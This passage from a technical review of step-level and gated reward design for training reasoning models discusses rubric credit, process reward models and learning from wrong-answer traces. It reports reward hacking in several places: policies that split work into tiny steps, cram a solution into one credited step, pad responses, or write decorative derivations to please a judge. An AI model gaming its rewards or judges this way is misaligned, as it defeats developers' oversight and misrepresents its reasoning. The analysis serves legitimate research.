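One of its examples shows why that condition matters. A candidate has to solve x² + 5x + 7 = 9x + 4 but drops the square while collecting terms, which gives x − 4x + 3 = 0, and then correctly finds x = 1. The examiner withholds the mark for solving a quadratic, because the slip has turned the problem into a much easier linear equation.

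The English exam board AQA calls marks of this kind follow-through marks. In a three-mark example from AQA's *Notes and guidance* (2024), students find one matrix and multiply it by another. A student who starts with the wrong matrix but multiplies it correctly gets two marks, and so does a student who starts with the right matrix but gets the product wrong. In general, though, a wrong final answer that follows correctly from an earlier slip earns the accuracy mark only if the mark scheme for that question allows it, and a student who gets the mark this way still can't get full marks on a question that isn't split into parts.

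An examiner who awards one mark for each operation in the library problem might give Response C three out of four, since its misreading removes only the subtraction. Response D would probably get one or two. Follow-through marking therefore ranks the consistent response above the disjointed one, as most teachers would.

Exam marking differs from reward in two ways. An examiner wants to find out what a student can do, while a reward changes what the policy will do next, over thousands of rollouts with the same judge. Exam marks are also absolute, so three out of four is worse than four out of four whoever else sat the exam. GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so C may rank highest only because the others are worse.

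Designers of step rewards might want to copy another SQA rule, which covers questions that print a result and ask candidates to show that it is true. Examiners do not normally give the last mark on these questions as follow-through. A candidate who makes an error and still arrives at the printed result has probably forced it, much as a policy does when it jumps to a memorised answer.

### How many steps an answer-only reward gets wrong

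Xie, Zhao and colleagues (*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, 2026) tried to count the good steps that get no credit when training rewards only the final answer. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, generate about 1,000 solutions to problems from a training set, then had a language model judge each step.

| Solutions | Number | Steps | Steps that the judge called wrong |
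|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, every step correct | 194 | 1,012 | 0 |
| Right answer, at least one wrong step | 194 | 916 | 350 |
| Wrong answer, every step correct | 18 | 101 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, at least one wrong step | 591 | 3,151 | 1,630 |

An answer-only reward would discourage the correct steps in wrong-answer solutions, which made up 49.9% of the steps in those solutions. It would also reinforce the wrong steps in right-answer solutions. Half of the right-answer solutions had at least one wrong step, and 18.2% of their steps overall were wrong.

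The judge had to assume that all the previous steps were right, so it should accept C's "10 + 4 = 14". The 49.9% is therefore closer to a measure of coherence than of step correctness, and it includes an unknown number of steps that follow properly from a mistake. The judge also saw the right answer, which may have made it more likely to reject last steps that reached a different one.

Only 18 of the 609 wrong-answer solutions (3%) had no step marked wrong. This is encouraging for supporters of step credit, because seamless reasoning to a wrong answer is the most worrying thing a step reward could reinforce. Even 18 is slightly surprising, since sound steps from true premises should lead to a right answer. In some of these solutions, the judge may have missed a mistake, the policy may have overlooked a case, or the answer key may have been wrong.

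But the 18 exclude responses like C, whose misreading counts as a wrong step. Such a response would be among the 591, and it might persuade a hurried reader as well as a flawless one would. The 591 averaged 5.3 steps, 2.8 of them wrong, so one wrong step followed by sound ones was probably not the usual pattern, though it could still describe a sizeable minority. The sample also comes from a model that had not yet trained on step rewards, so it can't show whether such training would make polished failures more common.

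### How step-wise rubric rewards work

Earlier rubric methods, such as Rubrics as Rewards (RaR), add all the criterion scores into a single number for the response. Xie and colleagues compare RaR with their own method, SRaR, which attaches each score to the step it was given for.

To write the rubrics, GPT-5 attempted each of about 16,500 problems several times. A check against the answer key sorted the attempts into right and wrong, and GPT-5 then compared the two groups and listed what separated them. There are three types of item besides the final answer:

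- A "suggest" item describes a step that a standard solution needs. For the library, one might be "subtracts the 10 borrowed books to get 30".
- A "pitfall" describes a likely mistake, such as treating the quarter that readers borrowed as the quarter that stayed.
- A "bonus" describes something optional, such as an unusually short derivation or a second method.

During training, a smaller judge model decides whether each item applies to a rollout and which step it belongs to. The suggest items share a budget of +0.8, the bonuses share +1 and the pitfalls share −1. If a rubric has four suggest items, each is worth 0.2. The algorithm adds up the credit at step k of rollout i to get dₖ,ᵢ, and compares it with step k in the other rollouts of the group:

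offset = (dₖ,ᵢ − μₖ) / σₖ

where μₖ and σₖ are the average and standard deviation of the credit at that step. The outcome gets its own advantage, calculated in the usual GRPO way from the answer check and a small reward for correct formatting. Each token then receives

advantage = outcome advantage + offset for its step.

A good step in a failed rollout can therefore get more credit than the rest of that rollout. Xie and colleagues give credit for bonus items whether or not the final answer is right, because a solver may use an elegant argument and then make an unrelated error. In practice this seems to be rare. Among 100 rollouts from across the training run, those with right answers satisfied 12.5% of their bonus items and those with wrong answers satisfied none. Rollouts with wrong answers still satisfied 24.7% of the suggest items, compared with 74.2% for those with right answers.

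It is less clear that SRaR gives credit for follow-through. The judge behind the 49.9% figure was told to assume that earlier steps were right, but the judge that sets the rewards is not. It decides whether the solver "correctly performed" the listed step, and the published example rubrics often include the value that the step should produce. If a library rubric says "adds the 4 returned books to get 34", C's 14 will probably fail. SRaR may therefore give C's later steps no credit, even though its diagnosis counts them among the steps that training wrongly penalises.

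Matching steps by number also pairs some steps that do different things. Response A adds the returned books in step 3 and D adds them in step 2, so the algorithm would compare D's addition with A's subtraction. Xie and colleagues instruct the policy to number its steps, but rollouts can still divide the work differently.

### What SRaR achieved

After 200 training steps, Qwen3-8B averaged 72.5% across six mathematics benchmarks with SRaR, 69.0% with RaR and 67.3% with DAPO, the answer-only baseline. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the scores were 75.8%, 73.1% and 72.3% respectively. SRaR had almost no lead over answer-only training on code. It was 1.9 percentage points ahead on one benchmark, level on two and 0.7 behind on the fourth.

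Xie and colleagues also report that the Faithful Reasoning Rate, the share of responses with a right answer and no wrong step, rose from 34.5% under RaR (10 of 29 usable responses) to 46.7% under SRaR (14 of 30). The test was one attempt at each of the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, and a difference of four problems could easily be luck. All 14 of SRaR's right answers were reached without a wrong step, but so were 10 of RaR's 12.

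The same test gives a very rough first look at polished failures after training. The original model gave 26 wrong answers, 4 of which had every step judged correct. RaR had 4 among 17, and SRaR had 3 among 16. These counts show no sign of a large increase, but the sample is too small to reveal a moderate one.

The evidence on self-correction loops is firmer, because it comes from 960 responses per model. A response counted as looping if, for example, it used more than 20 self-correction phrases or started again at step 1. RaR looped in 48.1% of responses and SRaR in 26.5%. Xie and colleagues blame RaR's loops on a rubric score that rewards visible effort such as rechecking. However, the original model looped even more often, at 56.8%, while using only 0.9 self-correction phrases per response. RaR used 25.4 and SRaR 14.8, so step-wise credit reduced the number of these phrases but left it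 far higher than before training.

Neither of these checks includes a model trained on answers alone, so they compare two ways of using a rubric. A bigger gap for this section is that we can't tell how much of the improvement, if any, came from crediting sound steps in failed solutions. SRaR's offsets also apply inside right-answer solutions, where they can discourage the bad steps that an answer check would reinforce. None of the reported ablations, which removed one part of the method at a time, withheld the offsets from wrong answers. Part of the improvement may also be GPT-5's knowledge, passed on through the rubrics.

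### Whether gaming the rubric can pay

Xie and colleagues claim that, because the outcome and the rubric have separate averages, "no rollout can inflate its overall advantage by gaming the rubric". A group of four rollouts is enough to test this. If one has the right answer, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The outcome advantage is then +1.73 for the right rollout and −0.58 for each wrong one. The example also assumes that the judge has matched at least one rubric item to step 2 in every rollout.

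| Rollout | Outcome advantage | Total at step 2 if rollouts 1 and 2 earn equal credit there | Total at step 2 if only rollout 2 earns credit there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: right answer | +1.73 | +2.73 | +1.15 |
| 2: wrong answer | −0.58 | +0.42 | +1.15 |
| 3: wrong answer | −0.58 | −1.58 | −1.15 |
| 4: wrong answer | −0.58 | −1.58 | −1.15 |

When two rollouts earn the credit, each gets an offset of +1. Rollout 2's second step ends up at −0.58 + 1 = +0.42, so training makes those tokens more likely even though the rollout failed. When only rollout 2 earns the credit, its offset is +1.73, and training reinforces its second step as strongly as the second step of the rollout with the right answer.

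The claim holds only in the narrow sense that rubric credit can't change the outcome part of the advantage. The policy learns from the sum of the outcome and rubric parts, which have the same scale by design. In the experiments, which used groups of eight, a lone credited step can get an offset of up to +2.65. The size of the original credit hardly matters, for the same reason that the weight on q didn't matter in the additive rule. If every answer in a group is wrong, the outcome part is zero (assuming equal formatting), and the policy learns only from the rubric part. DAPO discards such groups. Xie and colleagues otherwise adopt its settings, but their published algorithm doesn't include this filter.

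Comparing rollouts with each other does protect SRaR to some extent. Without this comparison, the policy learned to put its entire solution into a single step that received all the credit, and average accuracy fell to 56.8%. The comparison stops rewarding a trick only once every rollout in the group uses it. Separating the outcome from the rubric mattered much less. A version that merged them into one score averaged 72.1%, against 72.5% for the full method.

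The +0.42 is right if rollout 2's second step is sound, because step credit is meant to reinforce sound steps. It is a problem if the judge is wrong about the step. Two of the researchers checked 664 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 89.3% of them. Where both they and the judge assigned an item to a particular step, they chose the same step 80.7% of the time. That is decent accuracy for a marker, but it leaves many errors that a policy could learn to exploit.

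### Stopping at the first error

A more cautious way to credit failed solutions is to reward only the steps before the first mistake. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that 88% of 3,000 wrong rollouts began with at least one correct step. On average, the error-free opening made up 34% of the steps. This is lower than the 49.9% that Xie and colleagues found across whole solutions, possibly because some sound steps come after an error. But the two teams used different models and judges, so the gap doesn't measure how many sound steps follow an error.

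The researchers also tested whether these openings were worth saving. On 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, all 32 of the model's attempts failed, but it found a right answer when it continued from one of its own error-free openings. This result is weaker than it sounds because the model had up to 1,024 further tries, 32 from each of up to 32 openings, and some fresh attempts might have succeeded as well.

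Their method, VPPO, uses a PRM only to find the first error. Tokens in a rollout with a right answer get a value of 1. In a rollout with a wrong answer, tokens before the error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. VPPO then subtracts the group's average from each value to get the advantage, without dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a group contains only Responses C and D, with steps of equal length. The first of D's four steps is error-free, so D averages 0.125. C has no error-free opening, so it averages 0, and the group averages about 0.06. D's first step gets an advantage of +0.44. Every other step in the group, including C's three consistent steps, gets −0.06.

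Even this limited credit led to reward hacking. The policy learned to split its work into many tiny steps, which moved more text ahead of the first error and into the rewarded part. Liu and colleagues countered this by leaving the end of the opening unrewarded, over a stretch as long as the question itself. That worked better than rewarding the whole opening, although they acknowledge that the length was an empirical choice. (For a problem as short as the library one, it would leave D with no reward at all.)

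The comparison includes a fairly direct test of the additive rule. The "Mixed" method adds a PRM's average step score to the answer reward and applies the total to the whole response. "RTS" gives wrong answers a partial reward based on how far the solution gets before its first error, also applied to the whole response. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Answer only (GRPO) | Mixed | RTS | VPPO |
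|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

VPPO did better than the answer check on all three models, by 1.4 to 1.9 points, while the additive reward did worse on all three. A reward for the whole response also reinforces the error and everything after it, whereas VPPO reinforces only the steps before the error. The models are small and the margins modest, but the pattern suggests that a developer who wants to credit sound steps should credit only those steps.

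Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, avoid a learned judge while the policy is still failing. When fewer than half of the rollouts solve a problem, the policy gets a version with sub-questions that lead up to the main one. A program checks every sub-answer against a key that the policy never sees. With m sub-questions, the reward is

R is the average of two numbers. The first is the share of the m sub-answers that are right, counting only up to the first wrong one. The second is 1 if all the sub-answers and the main answer are right, and 0 otherwise.

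The library problem might have three sub-questions, with answers of 10 books borrowed, 30 left and 34 after the returns. A rollout that gives 10, 30, 36 and then 18 earns 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.33, for its first two sub-answers. It gets nothing for correctly halving 36. A rollout like Response B, which gives 8, 30, 34 and 17, earns zero despite its right final answer, because its first sub-answer is wrong. This strict rule is meant to prevent the policy from getting credit for later sub-answers by guessing.

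Training on DAPO-Math problems with this reward gave an average accuracy of 65.9%, compared with 55.8% under ordinary GRPO. A second stage, which scores the reasoning only when the final answer is right, added 0.5 points. On another set of training problems, the first stage added 8.8 points and the second 2.4. Partial credit may not account for all of the first stage's gain, because the sub-questions also give the policy examples of how to break a problem down.

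VPPO and SCOPE-RL both credit sound steps in a wrong solution, but neither credits coherent reasoning after a mistake. Response C, which is wrong from its first sentence, would get no credit from either. This often matters little, because the policy can learn the same steps from Response A, which adds the returned books and halves the total using the right numbers. An exam candidate gets only one attempt, while a policy gets eight or more, so only the examiner has to look for those skills in a flawed script.

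The loss is greater when every rollout makes the same early mistake. No rollout then carries out the later steps with the right numbers, and if the reward stops at the first error, the policy can learn nothing about those steps until some attempt avoids the mistake. Follow-through credit could be most useful in this case, but the reward would also depend most heavily on the judge, because the group would contain no right answer to compare with a convincing wrong one.

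## The case for scoring the process only when the answer is right

The gated rule, R = c(0.6 + 0.4q), uses process scores only to rank right answers against one another. SRaR has no gate, so it adds step credit to both right and wrong rollouts.

Supporters of scoring the process only when the answer is right expect the judge to make mistakes and want to limit the harm. Under this rule, the judge can at worst favor a lucky or padded answer over a sound one, and the policy still learns to produce right answers. If the judge scored wrong answers too, it could reinforce the errors in them. Liu and colleagues lend this caution some support in their survey of reward models, where they find the advantage of process reward models less clear in reinforcement learning than in choosing among finished solutions.

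### Training with and without the gate

Code is a good place to test the gate, because a program can check the outcome. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, did this with a method that they first published as *Posterior-GRPO*. Their reward is

R = format + outcome + outcome × process

where format is 1 if the response uses the required tags, outcome is 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise, and process is a learned score between 0 and 1. A well-formatted program that passes earns between 2 and 3, and one that fails earns 1.

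To train the scorer, the researchers had a language model write reasoning for each problem, then an improved version and a version with planted flaws in its facts, logic or coherence. The scorer learned to score the better version in each pair higher. It was still mediocre at telling good reasoning from flawed reasoning, choosing correctly in 62.6% of 219 hand-checked pairs, when guessing would get 50%.

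Even so, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 58.5% on the coding benchmarks with the gated reward, compared with 54.9% after answer-only GRPO, and its responses on one benchmark were 23.4% shorter. With the same scorer, a mathematical policy improved from 48.0% to 51.5% on three benchmarks, though more than half of that gain came from solving two more problems on AIME 2024.

Fan and colleagues then loosened the gate in two ways and compared the first 500 training steps. One version multiplied the process score by the share of tests passed, so nearly working code received most of it. The other added the process score to the total. Both did worse than the hard gate, and addition did worst. With addition, the process score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while the code stopped improving.

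This additive reward gave the process more weight than 0.6c + 0.4q does. The process counted as much as the outcome, so a failing program with perfect reasoning could earn 2, the same as a passing program with the worst reasoning. A smaller process weight would prevent that tie but, as with the additive rule, would not help in a group where every program fails.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a similar failure in an agent that answers questions by searching for evidence. The reward added points for good behaviour, such as citing sources and searching economically, to points for the answer. By step 1,000 the training score had reached about 0.50, but accuracy on separate test questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma argues that new weights would only have moved the problem, since the agent could still collect behaviour points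 without being right. The replacement was a smooth gate:

R = F + F·σ(F)·b

Here F measures how much the answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer, from 0 to 1, and b is the total for behaviour. The function σ(F) is 1/(1 + e^(−F)). The multiplier on b is 0 when F is 0, 0.31 when F is 0.5 and 0.73 when F is 1.

A good reason to use a smooth gate is that a nearly right answer still gets some credit for its behaviour. Verma prefers one partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that shouldn't matter much, because GRPO never differentiates the reward. In Verma's comparisons, training without the gate did not collapse but gave worse results, and a gate with a fixed weight did worst of the variants that changed the reward's structure. These are one practitioner's runs on a small budget, but they are consistent with the coding experiment's results when process points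 are available separately.

### A closer look at the H2R comparison

The most detailed figures on gates come from Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*. They built a set of 151 mathematics problems, each with three linked questions, and trained policies to answer the last one, which usually asks for a proof. During training the policy also sees solutions to the first two questions as hints, but it gets no hints in the test. A judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, marks the answer right or wrong and gives the reasoning a score p from 1 to 5. The reward is

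R = 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4) if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong.

A right answer therefore earns 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0, and scores of 4 and 5 earn the same reward. Tu and colleagues compared this hard gate with a soft gate, which lets wrong responses keep some reward, and with a plain weighted sum.

| Gate | Accuracy | Equivalent out of 46 test problems | Wrong responses with a process score of 3 or more |
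|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 45.65% | 21 | 0.0% |
| Soft | 41.30% | 19 | 18.7% |
| None | 39.13% | 18 | 34.2% |

Training used 105 of the problems, which left only 46 for the test, so the hard gate's lead is two or three problems. The hard gate's 45.65% is the average of three runs, which solved 20, 21 and 22 problems. Other versions of the method varied more. Without hints, for example, the same model solved 11, 15 and 16 problems in three runs.

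Tuning also helped the hard gate. Tu and colleagues tried it with nine combinations of the base weight (0.6 in the formula) and the threshold (4), and the 45.65% is the best result. The other eight combinations scored between 39.4% and 42.8%, and the soft gate's 41.30% is better than three of those.

The results for different base weights are an even simpler sign of noise. Tu and colleagues sampled two rollouts per problem, so GRPO gives the better one an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the difference between their rewards. Changing the base weight can't change which of the two earns more, so under the standard formula it should have no effect on training. Yet accuracy was 42.75% with a base weight of 0.5, 45.65% with 0.6 and 42.03% with 0.7. If accuracy can vary by 3.6 points across settings that should train identically, the 4.35-point difference between the hard and soft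 gates is weak evidence that either gate is better.

The 0.0% in the last column, which looks like the strongest result, probably holds by construction. It probably counts wrong responses that earned reward for a high process score, and a hard gate makes that number zero by definition. It can't be the share of wrong responses that the judge scored high. The hard-gate policy averaged a process score of 3.89 over all its test responses, but if none of the 25 wrong answers had scored above 2, the average would have been at most 3.37, even with all 21 right answers scoring 5. Nothing in the setup forces that share to zero either, since the judge's instructions limit p to 3 when the answer is wrong, which still counts as high, and the gate changes only the reward.

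Other figures are also inconsistent. The policy's average reward on the test was 0.35, which would mean that its right answers had an average process score below 2. That can't be true of the same responses if their overall average process score was 3.89.

The gate in H2R also depends on the judge it is meant to control. No program can check most of these proofs, so o3-mini compares each one with a human solution and scores both correctness and process in a single reply. If it marks a wrong proof as correct, the gate opens and the proof can earn the process reward too. Two of the researchers checked 20 randomly chosen responses and agreed with o3-mini's verdict on 19. That is encouraging, but a policy can still find and exploit an error that occurs once in 20 responses.

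The comparison does address the right question. If the ungated version kept the same weights, a wrong response could earn at most 0.3 and a right one at least 0.7. With two rollouts per group, removing the gate would then change training only when both were wrong, which is the case in dispute. A larger test with the same design would be worth running.

### Other ways to tie the process to the answer

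A developer who distrusts learned judges can gate a process score that needs none. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, train models to reason about images and compare the result of each step with a worked solution. Their reward is

R = 0.10f + 0.25c + 0.75·c·m·(1 + 0.15k)

where f is 1 if the format is valid, c is 1 if the answer is right, m is the share of the response's steps whose results match the reference, and k is 1 if the last step agrees with the stated answer. The factor c in the last term is the gate.

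In the library problem, the reference results would be 10, 30, 34 and 17. Response A matches all four and scores 1.21. Response B matches three and scores 1.00, while C and D get 0.10 for their format. A solver might instead halve every quantity at the start and calculate 20 − 5 + 2 = 17. This method is valid, but only the last result matches, so it scores 0.57, well below B, which made two errors that cancelled out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that valid alternatives can lose credit.

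The formula also has a loophole, because extra steps lower m but missing steps do not. A response with the single step "17 books stay" matches on every step it has, so it scores 1.21, the same as the full solution. A policy that has memorised an answer therefore gets no extra reward for deriving it.

Across three model sizes, the trained models scored on average 3.6 to 4.4 percentage points higher than the models they started from. These gains come from the whole procedure, which also trains the models to imitate worked solutions and find errors. Li and colleagues did not test the gate's effect separately, so their results show only that a gated reward can be part of a successful method.

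Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, tie the process score to correctness more loosely, by filtering the criteria instead of the responses. The policy writes its own criteria for good reasoning on each problem, such as avoiding tangents, and a separate model checks which responses meet them. A criterion counts only if some responses meet it and others do not, and if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with correctness. The policy also earns reward for the share of its criteria that pass this test, which encourages it to write more informative ones.

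A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer −1, and the surviving criteria add between 0 and 1. Good reasoning can therefore raise a wrong response's score, but a right response always scores higher.

The filter rewards coherence only on problems where coherence correlates with right answers. Suppose one criterion for responses A to D is "each step follows correctly from the one before". Only A and C meet it. Since only A and B are right, the criterion has zero correlation with correctness, and the filter drops it. "Subtracts the borrowed books before adding the returns" survives because only A and B do that.

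An irrelevant criterion can also pass by chance. If four of eight rollouts are right and four meet the criterion, its correlation with correctness will exceed 0.2 about 24% of the time. This may not do much damage, since different irrelevant criteria would pass on each problem, but it makes the process score noisy.

This method averaged 48.3% across seven test sets with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 46.9% for answer-only training. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the averages were 42.9% and 42.1%. Sheng and colleagues also trained a policy on the criteria alone, without directly rewarding the answer, and its accuracy still improved. Training on random scores did not improve accuracy. The criteria-only training still depended on the answer key, which was used to determine which criteria counted.

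### When every rollout fails

The main objection to all these gates is that they add nothing on problems the policy can't yet solve. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight rollouts contains no right answer with probability (1 − p)⁸. That is about 6% when p is 0.3, but 66% when p is 0.05 and 92% when p is 0.01. The gate then removes the process scores that could have distinguished the rollouts. The correlation filter has the same limitation, because no criterion can correlate with correctness when every answer is wrong.

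*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured how common these groups are. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got no reward on 45.6% of prompts from MATH and 82.9% from the harder DAPO-MATH. One pass of GRPO through the data reduced these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model did little better, at 39.3% and 77.5% after training. On these prompts, a gated reward adds no information beyond an answer check. It does add information when every answer is right, but the policy needs the least help on those problems.

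Agrawal and colleagues propose almost the opposite of this section's position. Their method uses a process reward model (PRM) only when every answer in a group is wrong. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, it uses the answer check alone, and when every answer is right, it does nothing.

In an all-wrong group, each step gets credit for its own PRM score and the scores of all the steps after it:

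cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_S

where rⱼ is the PRM's score for step j and S is the number of steps. The method then normalises these sums across all the steps in the group, as GRPO does with rewards, to get each step's advantage.

*Stop Summation* attributes much reward hacking to adding up later scores, and a small example shows the risk. If the PRM gives 0.5 to every step of two wrong rollouts, one with four steps and one with eight, the first step of the short rollout gets an advantage of +0.08 and the first step of the long one gets +1.90. Since every step has the same score, the difference comes only from length.

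Despite this, the method did better than ordinary GRPO. Averaged over six benchmarks, it scored 27.8% against GRPO's 24.8% with the smaller model, and 43.6% against 42.0% with the larger one. The headline gains of 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements, so solving three AIME problems instead of two counts as a 50% gain. Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, reached 26.6% with the smaller model, so part of the gain may be possible without judging any steps.

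Using the PRM only as a fallback had a much larger effect. The smaller policy averaged 10.0% when it trained on the product of its PRM step scores with no answer check, and 26.7% when it used that product only in groups where every answer was wrong. This suggests that a PRM can give some credit to wrong answers without ruining training, as long as the answer check determines the reward whenever it can. But because the PRM-only version had no answer check, the comparison is clearer evidence for the value of that check than for the value of crediting failed solutions.

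The fallback is also likely to work less well on harder problems, where it relies most on the PRM. Agrawal and colleagues found that PRM scores agreed reasonably well with correctness on MATH-500 but much less well on the harder DAPO-MATH.

Verma accepts the objection and treats it as a question of when to apply the gate. In this view, a gate can fix reward hacking but can't get a policy's training started. Before applying it, a developer can train the policy to imitate worked solutions, begin with easier problems, or give partial credit. The first two remedies are consistent with scoring the process only when the answer is right, because they only make right answers more common. Partial credit relaxes that principle by rewarding some wrong answers, as SCOPE-RL does before its gated second stage.

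The hints in H2R serve a similar purpose to the easier problems. Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved about 21% of the final questions without hints and about 30% with expert hints. With two rollouts per group and the same chance of success on every problem, that increase would cut the share of groups with no right answer from about 62% to 49%. This may be why the hints made more difference than the gate. In the gate comparison, the mathematical model averaged 30.43% without hints and 39.13% with them, even without the gate.

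None of these remedies helps when a good solution fails for a trivial reason. Fan and colleagues found programs that had high-quality reasoning but failed their tests because of errors as small as a missing import. A hard gate gives that reasoning no credit. If other rollouts in the group pass, training also discourages the reasoning along with the mistake.

### Decoration around a right answer

Scoring the process only when the answer is right can't verify that the reasoning produced the answer. A policy that can already produce the answer can write a derivation afterward to get a high score from the judge. Right answers with invalid reasoning are common enough to make this a practical concern.

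In ReCode, the scorer is given the problem and the reasoning but not the program. A policy could therefore describe one algorithm, implement another and receive the full process reward as long as the code passed. Fan and colleagues knew that the reasoning and the code can differ, and they removed such cases when they built their 219 test pairs, but the training reward has no similar filter.

Training favors decoration most when every answer in a group is right, because the rewards then differ only through the process score. Suppose the judge gives a plain version of Response A a score of 0.90, and gives 0.95 to a version with headings and a sentence saying the result has been verified. Under the gated rule, they receive rewards of 0.96 and 0.98. In a group of two, those rewards become advantages of −1 and +1, so training discourages the plain right answer as strongly as it would discourage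 a wrong one. As the policy improves, more groups will contain only right answers, and the judge's stylistic preferences will have more influence on training.

Responses became more elaborate after H2R training. On two years of AIME problems, their average length rose from 598 to 1,089 tokens, and phrases announcing a sub-goal rose from 0.4 to 1.8 per response. Accuracy also rose, so some of the extra text may have been useful reasoning. The shorter responses in the ReCode experiment show that a gated reward doesn't always lead to padding. The scorer in that experiment was trained on examples in which removing redundant steps counted as an improvement, so the scorer's training may matter as much as the gate.

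Developers can reduce the problem by rewarding reasoning only if it helps another model succeed, as TraceLift does. But a sound explanation would then get no credit when the other model could always find the answer by itself.

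## What models learn from reasoning that ended in a wrong answer

Giving credit to a wrong solution makes sense only if a model can learn something useful from it. Several research groups have tested this without using any reward. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a student model learns to imitate solutions that another model, the teacher, has already written. For each trace (a complete written solution, including its answer), training reduces the loss

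L = −Σ log p(yₜ | problem, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the trace's t-th token and p is the probability the student gives it. Developers normally throw away traces with wrong answers before this training starts. These researchers trained students on the discarded traces alone.

### Training on failures alone

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had a 4-billion-parameter model write 16 reasoning traces for each of 3,000 mathematics problems. An automatic checker sorted the 48,000 traces into 22,222 with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones, and the researchers trained separate copies of each student model on the two sets. Training on the wrong-answer traces produced 94.7% as much improvement as training on the right-answer traces, averaged over four students and two versions of the loss.

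Other studies used different teacher models. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) sampled 64 solutions per problem from a 27-billion-parameter model and, where possible, kept one correct and one incorrect solution. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used teachers smaller than their students. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used about 4,600 long traces with correct answers and about 4,600 with wrong ones. The traces often include expressions of doubt and backtracking.

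| Experiment | Student | Before training | Wrong answers only | Right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, five mathematics tests | Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 43.2% | 42.8% |
| The same | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 26.7% | 29.2% |
| Yuan and colleagues, four mathematics tests and one science test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.71% | 43.77% | 50.76% |
| The same | Qwen2.5-32B | 38.92% | 55.94% | 59.83% |
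| Li, Cao and colleagues, four mathematics tests | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 54.2% | 63.1% | 66.3% |
| Chandra and colleagues, MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 12% | 18.3% | 22.3% |
| The same, Countdown puzzles | Gemma-2-2B | 0% | 16% | 36% |

Every student in the table improved, and training on right answers helped more in all but one row. Some of the improvement probably comes from the student learning how to set out an answer. Gemma-2-2B scores 12% on MATH when the prompt contains only the problem and 17% when it also includes four worked examples, which is almost as high as its score after training on wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 14.1% on the science test, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The gap between the last two columns is therefore more informative than the gain over the untrained model.

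Chandra and colleagues also found that a student model scored higher on MATH after training on wrong traces from the teacher than on correct solutions written by people, 18.3% to 16.2% over five runs. This doesn't mean that errors improve the training data. When the teacher paraphrased the human solutions, the student's best score rose from 17% to 20%, so the human solutions did worse partly because their style is harder for the student to imitate.

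Results outside mathematics are less consistent. *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) trained a Llama student model on reasoning traces for reading-comprehension questions, then tested it for social bias. Training on wrong-answer traces alone gave significantly worse results than training on right-answer traces, and a mixture fell in between.

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, found nearly the opposite with two balanced sets of mathematical traces, one with right answers and one with wrong answers. Their 7-billion-parameter student scored 53.5% on mathematics after training on either set. On general reasoning, it scored 66.2% after training on the wrong answers and only 51.4% after the right ones. However, a language model classified 2,599 of the 3,660 wrong mathematical traces as "Evaluation System" errors, a label that suggests a problem with the answer check rather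 than the reasoning. If so, much of the reasoning in the "wrong" set may have been sound, which could explain why training on it did no harm, but not why it led to a higher score on general reasoning. With traces from general-knowledge questions, where only 23% of the wrong ones had that label, the wrong-answer set's advantage on mathematics was 3.6 points for the same student and disappeared for the two largest students.

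### Sound steps among the errors

The simplest explanation for these results is that failed traces still contain a lot of good reasoning. Xie and colleagues judged about half the steps in wrong solutions to be correct. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong-answer traces from their main teacher and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten right-answer traces and found faulty reasoning in four. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the two training sets differ less than their labels imply.

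An example from Yu and colleagues is much like Response C. The problem asks for the product 8/4 × 12/8 × … × 2008/2004, where nearly everything cancels, leaving 502. The failed trace starts counting at 2 instead of 1, cancels the terms of the resulting product correctly, and gets 503/2. Imitating this trace exposes a student to one wrong index and a good demonstration of cancelling. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong traces were "near-correct" in this way, so their result doesn't extend to reasoning that breaks down completely.

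Chandra and colleagues did test that kind of reasoning. They told the teacher to write solutions in which every step used invented formulas. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the solution uses a square root and a cube root to calculate how many lemons are needed for 4 gallons. It gets 9.26 instead of 3. They mixed these traces in different proportions with traces that reached the right answer, and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

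| Share of completely flawed traces | Best accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

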